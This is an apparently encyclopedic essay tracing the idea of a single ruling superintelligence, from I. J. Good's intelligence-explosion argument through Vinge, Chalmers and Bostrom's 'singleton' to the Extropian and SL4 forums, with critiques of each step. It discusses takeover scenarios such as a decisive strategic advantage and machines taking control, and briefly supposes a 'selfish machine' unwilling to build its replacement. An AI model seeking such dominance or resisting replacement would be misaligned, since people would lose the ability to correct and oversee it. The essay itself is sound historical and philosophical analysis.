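# The idea that history ends in one superintelligent AI: its origins in futurist forums and the arguments for and against it

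## What the claim says and how its parts fit together

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in the future at which intelligence beyond the human level changes history so much that older ways of forecasting stop working. Most writers expect that intelligence to be a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far above the human level in nearly every field, and most expect it to run on computers. Some go further and hold that the process ends with one superintelligence governing everything else, and a few of them think the world needs such a ruler.

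This claim has no single author. It came together between 1965 and the early 2000s, out of arguments about computer design, competition and world government. People discussed it on a small set of internet forums, chiefly the Extropians list, a 1990s email list for people who favoured life extension, free markets and human enhancement, and SL4, a mailing list that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded for discussing the singularity. In *What is the Singularity?*, the futurist John Smart (2001) estimated that only a few tens of thousands of people had come across the idea, mostly through the web. Singularitarians, people who expect the singularity and work to bring it about or make it go well, went out of fashion as a movement, but Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, credit them with a deep effect on how many technical experts now think about advanced AI.

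### The five steps

Written out in order, the claim runs as follows.

1. Machines that surpass people at intellectual work will also design better machines than people can.
2. Progress will therefore speed up, with no limit near enough to matter.
3. Competition means that nobody can stop this.
4. The first such machine will outrun all the others.
5. One ruling intelligence is where history tends, or what it needs.

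The statistician I. J. Good supplied steps 1 and 2 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, named the event in 1983 and added step 3 in 1993. Yudkowsky worked on step 4 from 1996 onward, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the terms for step 5 from about 2002.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better at it than its own designers were. He expected this to lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine ability caused by machines designing better machines. Later writers call the loop recursive self-improvement. An AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, and the successor does the same. The generation time is how long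 one round takes. Yudkowsky uses the term seed AI for an AI built to improve its own design from a modest start.

Whether the loop runs away depends on how much each gain contributes to the next. This is often written as dA/dt = kA^p, where A is ability, k is a constant and p is the growth exponent. Growth is slower than exponential when p is below 1, exponential when p equals 1, and so fast when p is above 1 that the equation gives an infinite value at a finite date. Few people believe ability would actually become infinite. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, interprets such a result as a sign that growth is about to enter a different regime, or that something the model leaves out will start to matter.

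Step 4 usually assumes a hard takeoff, in which an AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence in days or months, too fast for others to respond. This would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevent all rivals from catching up.

The key term in step 5 is *singleton*, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or an uploaded human mind (one copied into a computer) that had been enhanced until it dominated the world. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from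 Earth will eventually form a singleton of some sort. He thought this more likely true than not.

### Where the chain can break

The steps are separate claims, although each sounds as if it follows from the one before. For each pair of consecutive steps, there is a simple case in which the earlier one holds and the later one fails.

Machines could go on designing better machines while each improvement took more work than the last. This is roughly what happened with computer chips. Engineers design new chips using computers that run on older ones, yet the pace of improvement never accelerated sharply. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) cites an economic review which found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up its regular doubling only by using vastly more labour and capital. A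 self-improvement loop with the same property would satisfy step 1 and still give steady or slowing progress. The comparison is imperfect because an AI that can do research, unlike a chip, adds researchers as well as better products. Thorstad replies that the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

Even if the loop would run away once started, it doesn't follow that someone must start it. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban merely ensures that somebody else gets there first, even if all the world's governments are terrified of the result. This argument is about politics and doesn't depend on the loop's speed. A world republic formed well before the technology was ready, with the power to inspect every large computer, could forbid the project, which would make step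 3 false. Bostrom lists avoiding dangerous arms races among the main things a singleton could do. So a single ruler established early enough by political means could prevent the steps that are supposed to produce one.

An unstoppable race to build superintelligence can also produce many superintelligent AIs. Vinge's own reasoning suggests this, because if every power wants the advantage, the leader will have many close rivals. The economist Robin Hanson has modelled a case in which cheap machine intelligence replaces human labour across the economy. In Sandberg's summary of the model, the economy doubles in months, where today's takes years. Such growth might well be impossible to stop, but it would occur across the whole economy, and no one machine need be ahead. Sandberg accordingly separates the question of whether a singularity is local (one entity or small group takes off) or global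 from the question of whether it is fast or slow. Yudkowsky also treated "Local versus Distributed Intelligence Explosions" as a separate topic in a later paper on the economics of the explosion.

Whether step 5 follows from step 4 depends on the leader's motives. Bostrom calls a singleton a plausible outcome of many scenarios in which one agency gains a decisive lead, because the agency *could* use its superiority to hold others back, but it might choose not to. For example, a company whose machine was two years ahead of every other could sell its services, publish its methods and let its rivals catch up, leaving no one in control.

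Step 5 can also come true without step 4. Bostrom points to a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. He suggests that a catastrophe, such as a war with weapons of mass destruction, could speed up this trend, much as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. A universal moral code that enforced itself would also count as a singleton. An objection to the runaway machine therefore applies to the version of the hypothesis in which the first superintelligent machine rules, but leaves a good part of the singleton hypothesis unaffected.

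Step 5 has a further gap, because "where history tends" is a forecast and "what it needs" is a value judgement. Bostrom accepts the forecast as probable but is more guarded about the value of the result. In his view, singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and if one goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, with no neighbour left to overtake it or take in its refugees.

Because the full claim needs all five steps, someone who gives each an 80 percent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about 33 percent. Fisher and Severini distinguish "strong" believers in a radical transformation by AI, who treat it as inevitable, from "weak" believers, who treat it as likely. They count Vinge as a strong believer and Bostrom as a weak one. Anyone who argues through these five steps that a machine ruler is inevitable has to treat every step as inevitable.

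Vinge didn't hold every part of the claim. His 1993 essay doesn't describe a single ruler, and it leaves open what the superhuman minds would be. He listed four routes to them: computers that "awaken", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building a pure AI. He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He doubted that speed alone could produce the strong kind, since a thousand years of a dog's thinking might not add up to any human insight. He guessed that even strong superhumanity would probably be a society of competent components. In a remark reproduced in Elon University's account of him, Vinge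 called his own vision "very narrow". He said that if people make machines as smart as themselves, smarter ones will soon follow, and that ends the human era. He declined to guess what happens afterwards, because things would be "completely unknowable".

### What people have meant by "singularity"

A fair amount of the confusion comes from the word "singularity" itself. Its earliest recorded use in this sense comes from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster technical progress and a coming "essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. In a 2001 interview quoted in the SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry, Vinge said his own idea was slightly different, because von Neumann was thinking of technological progress in general, while he meant a change caused by technology creating something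 smarter than a human being. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the word for a span of time rather than a single point. His 2005 definition, repeated in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, describes a "future period" of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly.

In a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought about the Singularity, each with a modest core claim and a bolder one.

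The accelerating-change school, in which he placed Kurzweil and Smart, holds that technological advances speed up later ones, so people who expect as much change in the future as they saw in the past will expect too little. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new inventions, including AI, will arrive.

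The core claim of Vinge's event horizon school is that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because knowing what a superior mind would do requires being at least as smart. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level.

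He counted Good and himself in the intelligence-explosion school. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggers 0.9 others on average, a single improvement leads to ten in total, counting itself, before the process dies out. At 1.1, the expected total has no bound, and improvement continues until it reaches a physical limit.

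Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast is incompatible with the event horizon, and also with the intelligence explosion, under which progress would by then be far ahead of the old curve. Similarly, anyone who holds that the world after superintelligence is absolutely unpredictable cannot consistently accept step 5, that this world will have one ruler.

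Sandberg surveyed the literature more widely and found nine meanings. The table compares them with the five steps, which Sandberg does not do himself.

| Meaning | What it amounts to | Relation to the five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | Step 2, with no need for step 1 |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds the development of better technology | A looser form of steps 1 and 2 |
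| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Steps 1 and 2 |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates minds smarter than human ones | The starting condition of step 1 |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict | None; it undercuts step 5 |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Nearest to step 5 |
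| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection pays more and more but ends in a crisis | Against step 2 |
| Inflexion point | Progress reaches its fastest pace and then slows | Against step 2 |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite in finite time | The extreme form of step 2 |

Sandberg notes that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. The inflexion point had a following, and the old Extropian FAQ defined the singularity that way, but Yudkowsky dismissed it as a definition without an argument. The phase transition has older, partly religious origins. Sandberg names the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin among its proponents, and some versions end with humanity merging into a superorganism. That would be a single ruling order of a sort, but very different from a machine that beat its rivals. None of the nine definitions includes steps 3 and 4, competition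 and the victory of the first machine.

Philosophers have since settled on a tighter definition. Thorstad, following Ammon Eden and colleagues, gives a singularity hypothesis three components: a quantity, a claim that the quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth will bring a discontinuity in human history. In the version he argues against, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving AI systems, and the discontinuity comes when control over human destiny passes to artificial agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He writes of agents in the plural, and his three components don't require that there be only one. AISafety.info, a site that introduces newcomers to AI safety, says that the word "singularity" is used inconsistently and that the AI alignment community no longer uses it much.

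## I. J. Good's argument that machines would design better machines

People had long written about machines overtaking humanity when I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, first suggested that machines would do it by designing better machines. Under his idea, the change would be a runaway process rather than a gradual one, because each generation of machines would improve the next.

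### Before 1965

Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, published *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. He observed that machinery was developing far faster than plants and animals had. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, quotes his suggestion that humans "are ourselves creating our own successors". Butler expected the machines to rule firmly but treat people kindly, because they would depend on people to feed and repair them and help them reproduce. Machines that depend on people in this way improve only as fast as people can improve them.

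Turing came closer to Good's argument in 1951. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, reports that Turing described how computers might learn and improve their abilities. Turing concluded that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another warning from the same year, in which Turing said that even if humans could keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. In these passages, though, the machines improve by learning rather than by building their successors.

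Von Neumann's remark about an "essential singularity" concerned technological progress in general, so it contributes less here than its fame suggests. Vinge wrote in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* that without superhuman minds, such progress would give people a glut of technical riches that they would never properly absorb.

Good (1959) argued in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a research lecture for IBM, that people could put a good enough machine to work designing an even better one. An "explosion" would then clearly occur, and machines would handle all the problems of science and technology, so nobody would need to work. He thought this could end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines dealt with the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

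The perceptrons of the title were simple artificial neural networks that learned to recognise visual patterns. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on AI risk, Barrat says that IBM asked Good to evaluate the perceptron in 1960. He says Good came to think such networks were as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine. Good's notes date the IBM paper to June 1959, so Barrat's date is probably a little late. When Good discusses "explosive" development in the same notes, he cites something he published in a statistics journal in 1951, the year of Turing's warnings.

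Those notes belong to *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), a short essay from an anthology that Good edited. Good presented the argument as a series of costs. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times as much, but a baby Newton or better would cost only a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good used "explosive" to mean far faster than any science had ever developed, which is much more modest than growth to infinity.

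Good also considered two possible obstacles. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling, because a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, could become hard to organise, like an oversized company. In that case, machines would translate languages and write poetry at great speed, but mostly without inspiration, and the main hope of an intelligence explosion would be specially bred human geniuses. Good thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

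The 1962 essay contains an early form of step 5, the single ruling intelligence, four decades before Bostrom introduced the terms for it. Good thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to hold a summit conference and decide to connect themselves together, which he called a possible route to world government. It's hard to tell how seriously he meant this, since he ended the passage with "Oracles of the world unite!" His scheme also differs a lot from the later story of one machine defeating its rivals, because his machine forms through a merger and is controlled by a human institution. He added that if machines communicated closely enough, whether there was one or several would be a matter of definition.

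### The 1965 paper

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* grew out of talks that Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963. He completed a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964, according to the acknowledgements reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

Good devotes about four of the paper's more than fifty pages to ultraintelligent machines and their value. The rest is mostly about meaning, information retrieval and how groups of neurons might represent ideas. He thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. He tried to provide some of that understanding with his "subassembly" theory, a modification of the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of how neurons work in groups. Good believed that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain vast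 artificial neural circuitry. He declined to guess what principles later machines would use, since ultraintelligent machines would design all of them.

Good opens the paper by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat connects this claim with the Cold War. In his reading, Good thought that the arms race, pollution and war had become too complex for people to handle, and that only better thinking could save them. Barrat also suggests that Good's wartime work influenced him, since he had already seen computing machines help defeat a mortal threat. That is a plausible guess about Good's motives, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true.

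In the famous paragraph of the next section, Good defines the ultraintelligent machine, infers an intelligence explosion, and concludes that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers often leave out this condition. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, ends his quotation just before it in *The Singularity* (2010). The condition shows that Good didn't expect people to know how to control such a machine. They would have to learn how from the machine itself, and a machine that wasn't already fairly cooperative would have little reason to teach them.

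The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, because it was easier to make human brains the usual way. In a reply that Barrat reproduces, Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that, if people could build that machine, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. His case depends heavily on this estimate, which assumes that a machine needs little more equipment to surpass every human mind than to match an ordinary one.

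Good expected the machines to create social problems, but thought they might also solve them, along with the older ones caused by "microbes and men". In 1962 he had given two examples of the new problems: overpopulation once disease was gone, and unemployment once cheap robots were common. He expected people to fear and respect the machines, and perhaps even love them.

### The inference and its gaps

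Good's central inference takes up only a couple of sentences. Written out with the steps he left unstated, it looks like this.

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine.
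5. So that machine can design one better than itself.
6. Its successor can do the same, and so can every later machine, without the gains shrinking away.
7. So machine intelligence explodes and leaves human intelligence far behind.

The first three lines are sound but establish very little. The definition already includes skill at designing machines, so nobody has to show that it comes with the other skills. The argument therefore applies only to machines that meet the whole definition. If a machine beat every person at mathematics, medicine and chess but designed computers no better than an average engineer, it wouldn't be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, and the argument wouldn't imply an intelligence explosion.

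The definition also compares the machine with individual people, however clever, but thousands of people with specialised equipment design and build a modern computer. Magnus Vinding raises this difficulty in *When Machines Improve Machines*, objecting that it takes a large collection of other tools to build each new tool. A machine could therefore outdo any single designer and still fall short of the industry that produced it.

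Good's definition guarantees only that the first ultraintelligent machine designs machines better than people do. The second machine might be better overall without being better at design. Even if it is better at design, the next improvement may be harder to find, as happened with computer chips. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the step from the first machine to an explosion is the part of his argument most open to doubt.

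Finally, the word "better" throughout the list implies that machines can be ranked from worst to best. That's reasonable if intelligence is a single quantity, like weight. But if it is a collection of abilities that can vary separately, each successor might be better in some ways and worse in others.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

Academics largely ignored Good's paper when it came out, and Chalmers notes that most later discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops. Chalmers aimed to state the argument precisely enough for opponents to see which premise to deny and what they would have to accept as a result.

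He uses three terms. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
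4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, which is far more cautious than most singularitarians were. He also attaches the phrase "absent defeaters" to every line. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a decision to ban the research. He doesn't think facts about AI alone can rule these out. His conclusion therefore doesn't support the idea that nobody can stop the process, which is step 3 of the larger claim.

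Chalmers's first premise is that a machine with human abilities will exist. Good mostly stated this as a forecast, but Chalmers gives two reasons for it. He argues that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. A critic could reply that the brain isn't mechanical or that evolution needed enormous luck, but Chalmers thinks the evidence favours the premise.

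The second premise takes the place of Good's "double the cost". It requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Nor is copying a brain into a computer, because a more accurate copy is still the same brain. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible. This argument is better support than Good's guess about cost, though it doesn't show that the next stage will be cheap.

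The third premise extends the argument from one improvement to an endless series of them. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and writes δ for the difference in intelligence between them. If every machine creates a successor that is more intelligent by at least δ, enough generations lead to AI++. This requires a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers this thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument and perhaps the best place for an opponent to attack.

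Good's argument could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because more intelligent machines aren't necessarily better at designing machines, or because returns diminish. For example, a 10 percent gain in one generation might lead to 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent, halving each time. The gains would never stop, but they would add up to only about 21 percent. At a steady 10 percent, the machines would pass 100 times their starting level in 49 generations. Good's reasoning is the same in both cases, so it gives no basis for predicting which will happen.

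Chalmers defends a weaker version of the thesis. It requires only that some type of system, not every possible mind, can keep producing better systems of its own type. The process can also eventually stop, since a hundred or so rounds could be enough. This answers the objection that nothing grows without limit, but the weaker thesis is still an empirical claim about how hard it is to improve AI.

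The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. If it works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other, perhaps a logarithmic one. An unending series of gains of size δ might also never add up to the distance between AI+ and AI++. To address this, Chalmers defines the gains as ratios and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. That definition requires an account of what it means for one mind to be 100 times as intelligent as another.

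The induction doesn't establish how fast this would happen. To justify "soon after", Chalmers adds that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than human brains. He treats a speed explosion, in which faster computers design still faster ones, as logically independent of the intelligence explosion, although the two would reinforce each other.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the argument's starting assumption. In *AI Cargo Cult*, he argues that intelligence isn't a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. He adds that humans don't have general-purpose minds and that AIs won't either. If one machine proves theorems superbly but plans experiments badly, and another does the reverse, there may be no answer to which is more intelligent, and a sequence of such machines needn't become more intelligent overall.

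Good's definition doesn't need a single scale of intelligence to compare machines with people. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, so it is ahead however the activities are weighted. Kelly can still doubt that anyone will build such a machine, but that is a different objection. His objection to a single scale is stronger against the later rounds of the loop, because a second ultraintelligent machine might beat the first at some activities and lose to it at others, while both remained far beyond people.

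Research on human intelligence doesn't settle the matter. Many psychologists accept a general factor, called *g*, that correlates with performance on many different mental tasks. Chalmers also cites opposing work, including an argument that *g* is a statistical artefact. He points out that even if the factor is real in people, the correlations behind it may not hold in machines.

He replies by removing the word "intelligence" from the argument. The argument needs only some capacity G that amplifies itself, meaning that a gain in G brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to create systems with G. He suggests programming ability as an example. If people can build a system that programs better than they do, and better programmers can build still better programmers, then programming ability explodes. A second capacity H, perhaps some kind of reasoning, explodes as well if large enough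 gains in G can always produce small gains in H.

Other writers describe a similar starting point. In a passage that Vinding quotes, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, start from an AI that is better than humans at designing AI. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recasts Good's question as one about the growth rates of cognitive reinvestment. Chalmers allows that the loop could begin with a system far below human level overall, if it could improve itself or design better systems.

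This responds well to the claim that Good's argument is meaningless, because only skill at AI research has to rise, and people can compare systems on that skill without agreeing on what intelligence is. But AI research itself requires several skills, including writing code, running experiments, and deciding which questions are worth the computing time. If machines improve quickly at writing code but slowly at choosing questions, the slower skill may limit overall progress, and the question about many dimensions arises again within AI research.

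Chalmers's reply also narrows the conclusion. He lists science, philosophy, making weapons, taking over the world, bringing about world peace and being happy as capacities that people might care about. Most of these don't amplify themselves, so they explode only if they correlate with a capacity that does, which he finds more plausible for science than for happiness. The larger claim about a single ruler depends on the capacity to take over the world, so somebody who accepts an explosion in programming ability still needs a separate reason to think that political and military power would rise with it.

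### Good's forecast and his change of mind

Good twice predicted when an ultraintelligent machine would arrive, and both dates passed without one. In 1962 he guessed 1978, "for what it is worth". In his 1965 paper he thought it more probable than not that one would arrive within the twentieth century and transform society in an unimaginable way.

This counts against the reasoning behind the dates, but it doesn't refute the inference, which is about what would happen if somebody built the machine. Good had estimated the machine's cost from the number of neurons in the human cortex, which he put at about ten billion, then wondered whether his estimate was too high because electronic components would be about a million times faster than neurons. In 2010, Chalmers thought the history of AI suggested that software was the biggest bottleneck, because researchers had to find the right algorithms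 and couldn't predict from hardware trends when they would. He mentions that Yudkowsky made a similar mistake in 1996 by using hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021, an estimate Yudkowsky later gave up. Good was much closer on the kind of machine to expect, since artificial neural networks did become central to AI.

Good's view of the outcome also changed. In 1998 he wrote a short third-person biography for the IEEE Computer Society, which was giving him its Computer Pioneer Award. In it he said he now suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper. He thought international competition meant that people couldn't prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony, but Leslie Pendleton, his long-time assistant, kept a copy and gave it to Barrat after Good's death.

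Barrat presents this as a U-turn. Good did reverse the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, but he had named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959, and the 1965 paper already made everything depend on the machine's docility. He also did not withdraw his argument for an explosion. His expectations about rivalry between countries changed more. In 1962 he had imagined the American and Russian machines joining together and leading the way to world government. By 1998 he thought such rivalry would stop anyone from keeping the machines under control, much as Vinge had argued five years earlier.

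## The online communities where the idea spread, and where their members went

In 1998, when Good wrote that he now suspected extinction, few academics were discussing his intelligence explosion. Most people who did discuss it belonged to a handful of email lists, and few of them worked on AI. Over the next twenty-five years, some list members and people they had persuaded founded research institutes, attracted wealthy donors and helped start companies that now build the most capable AI systems.

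### The forums and their members

| Forum or organisation | Started | Who started it | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Extropy* magazine | 1988 | Max More and Tom Morrow | Overcoming human limits with technology |
| Extropians list | 1991 | The Extropy Institute | The same, by email |
| Everything-list | 1998 | Wei Dai | Whether every possible universe exists |
| Singularity Institute | 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Building a safe superintelligent AI |
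| SL4 | About 2000 | Yudkowsky | The singularity |
| Singularity Summits | 2006 | The Singularity Institute | Yearly public conferences |
| Overcoming Bias | 2006 | Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky | Errors in human reasoning |
| LessWrong | 2009 | Yudkowsky | Reasoning, decision theory and AI |

More was a British philosophy student in Los Angeles when he and Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, developed their ideas about "extropy", the opposite of entropy. They founded the Extropy Institute in 1990 with the futurist FM-2030, according to *The Subculture*, a history of the movement. By then the community had grown from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* describes the institute as the first information centre for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits.

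The movement stayed small. *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the Observer newspaper (McClellan, 1995), reported about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people following the email list. The institute was an office upstairs in More's apartment, and More admitted to McClellan that it was only just getting by. Activity on the list varied a lot. It carried just 24 messages between 23 May and 3 June 1994, according to the list's own statistics, which Wilson (1994) forwarded that June to the Cypherpunks, an email list about cryptography and privacy.

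McClellan met computer programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians. They hoped to live indefinitely, and many had paid for cryonics, the freezing of a body or brain after death so that somebody might later revive it. They also expected to copy their minds into computers and travel to other stars. According to More, private owners should take over the oceans and the air, because nobody could then pollute them for free. He thought a society needed a system that could keep reconfiguring itself without people at the center setting prices.

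These political views fit badly with step 5 of the larger claim, the single ruling intelligence. More's notice to the list, *Extropy Institute information* (1997), included the inevitability of "centralized, coercive governance" among the dogmas that Extropians challenged. Yudkowsky's later designs for an AI with power over the whole world therefore went against a founding principle of the forum where he started.

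Wei Dai, a computer engineer, started the everything-list to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. That idea has no obvious connection with AI, but Dai was already interested in the singularity, and so were many of the people who joined.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to build safe advanced AI himself. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) recounts that the institute later stopped trying to bring such AI closer and turned to the dangers it would pose, although it isn't clear exactly when. The SL4 list took its name from Yudkowsky's scale of "future shock levels", which ran from 0 (people at ease with the technology they already had) to 4 (people at ease with the singularity). He put nanotechnology and uploading at level 3. The list was for people who already accepted that a singularity was possible, so its main question was no longer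 whether to take the idea seriously.

People paid to hear these discussions at the Summits. Overcoming Bias was a blog about errors in reasoning, but in 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky also used it to debate whether one self-improving AI would surpass all others. Yudkowsky's essays from the blog became the core reading of LessWrong.

### Uploading, nanotechnology, enhancement and AI

For the Extropians, AI was one hope among several. In his 1997 notice, More listed it last among several aims, after longer life, greater intelligence, clearer thinking, better control of one's own psychology and leaving the planet. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine's 17 issues, singles out six contributors, of whom only Hans Moravec, a roboticist, was a prominent AI researcher. J. Storrs Hall and Ralph Merkle were known for nanotechnology, Nick Szabo and Hal Finney for cryptography, and Gregory Benford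 for physics and science fiction. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, did give the keynote address at the Extropians' 1995 conference.

An exchange from November 1996 shows how these hopes competed. Yudkowsky, then 17, suggested that the list write a standard letter to introduce outsiders to the singularity. He thought the idea would spread faster than Extropian culture as a whole because it was smaller and easier to grasp. He proposed the title "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". The outline began with computers doubling in power, followed by minds that improve themselves. It then covered a doomsday faction, an uploading faction, nanotechnology replacing the economy, and "gray goo", the danger that tiny self-copying machines would consume everything. It ended with the replacement of human society and the end of history.

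Finney (1996), in a reply headed *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, doubted most of the timetable. He wrote that people had predicted breakthroughs in AI since the 1950s, but progress had been almost non-existent. Uploading would need breakthroughs in very many areas, and the experiments might expose conscious minds to pain or horror. Nanotechnology needed an assembler, a machine that builds things atom by atom, but the obvious tool for building one was another assembler. An assembler would contain millions of atoms, and researchers had recently spelled "IBM" with a few dozen. He thought biotechnology and self-assembling molecules were more promising.

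Finney also argued that the feedback loop behind a runaway had started long ago, since engineers were already using fast computers to design faster ones, and that it was producing ordinary exponential growth. If everyone began to think ten times as fast, progress might be ten times faster by the clock, but it would seem no faster to the people living through it. He also pointed out that the runaway in one of Vinge's novels came largely from a group mind, whereas Extropians preferred to imagine improved individuals.

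Despite these objections, Finney called the outline a plausible "big picture" of human history. That seems typical of how the idea survived criticism. He questioned each technology separately, but only its timing, so his objections implied that the singularity would come later, without making it less likely in the end. A prediction with several possible routes and no deadline is very hard to disprove. This is only one message from one member, and it also shows that people on the list could criticise the idea freely.

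Of the three technologies that Finney doubted, only AI has since advanced quickly. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler or uploaded a person. His doubts were reasonable for the AI of 1996, but the methods that later succeeded needed far more data and computing power than anyone had then. More remains doubtful about the speed of change, and argues in a recent essay, *Putting Brakes on the Singularity*, that economics and other non-technical factors will slow AI's practical effects.

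### How the lists worked on ideas

The same people appeared in several forums. Dai (2010), in *everything-list and the Singularity*, told subscribers to his everything-list that interest in the list's subject was very strongly correlated with interest in the singularity. His announcement founding the list had cited papers by the physicist Max Tegmark, Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. By 2010, Tegmark and Bostrom were advisers to the Singularity Institute, and Schmidhuber had spoken at a Summit. Dai had also visited the institute for a workshop and found that many people there had been reading the everything-list for years. This is good evidence that the two circles overlapped, but weaker evidence about belief, because a scientist can speak at a conference or join an advisory board without expecting a singularity.

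This overlap makes agreement look more impressive than it is. A reader who sees an argument on four forums may think four groups reached the same conclusion independently, when a few dozen people had brought it from one forum to the next.

The lists kept archives, so newcomers could read years of earlier argument and members could link to an old answer instead of writing it again. However, members of the Extropians list had agreed to keep the early years private, and the public archive begins only in 1996, so it is hard to tell who first made many of the arguments that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later published.

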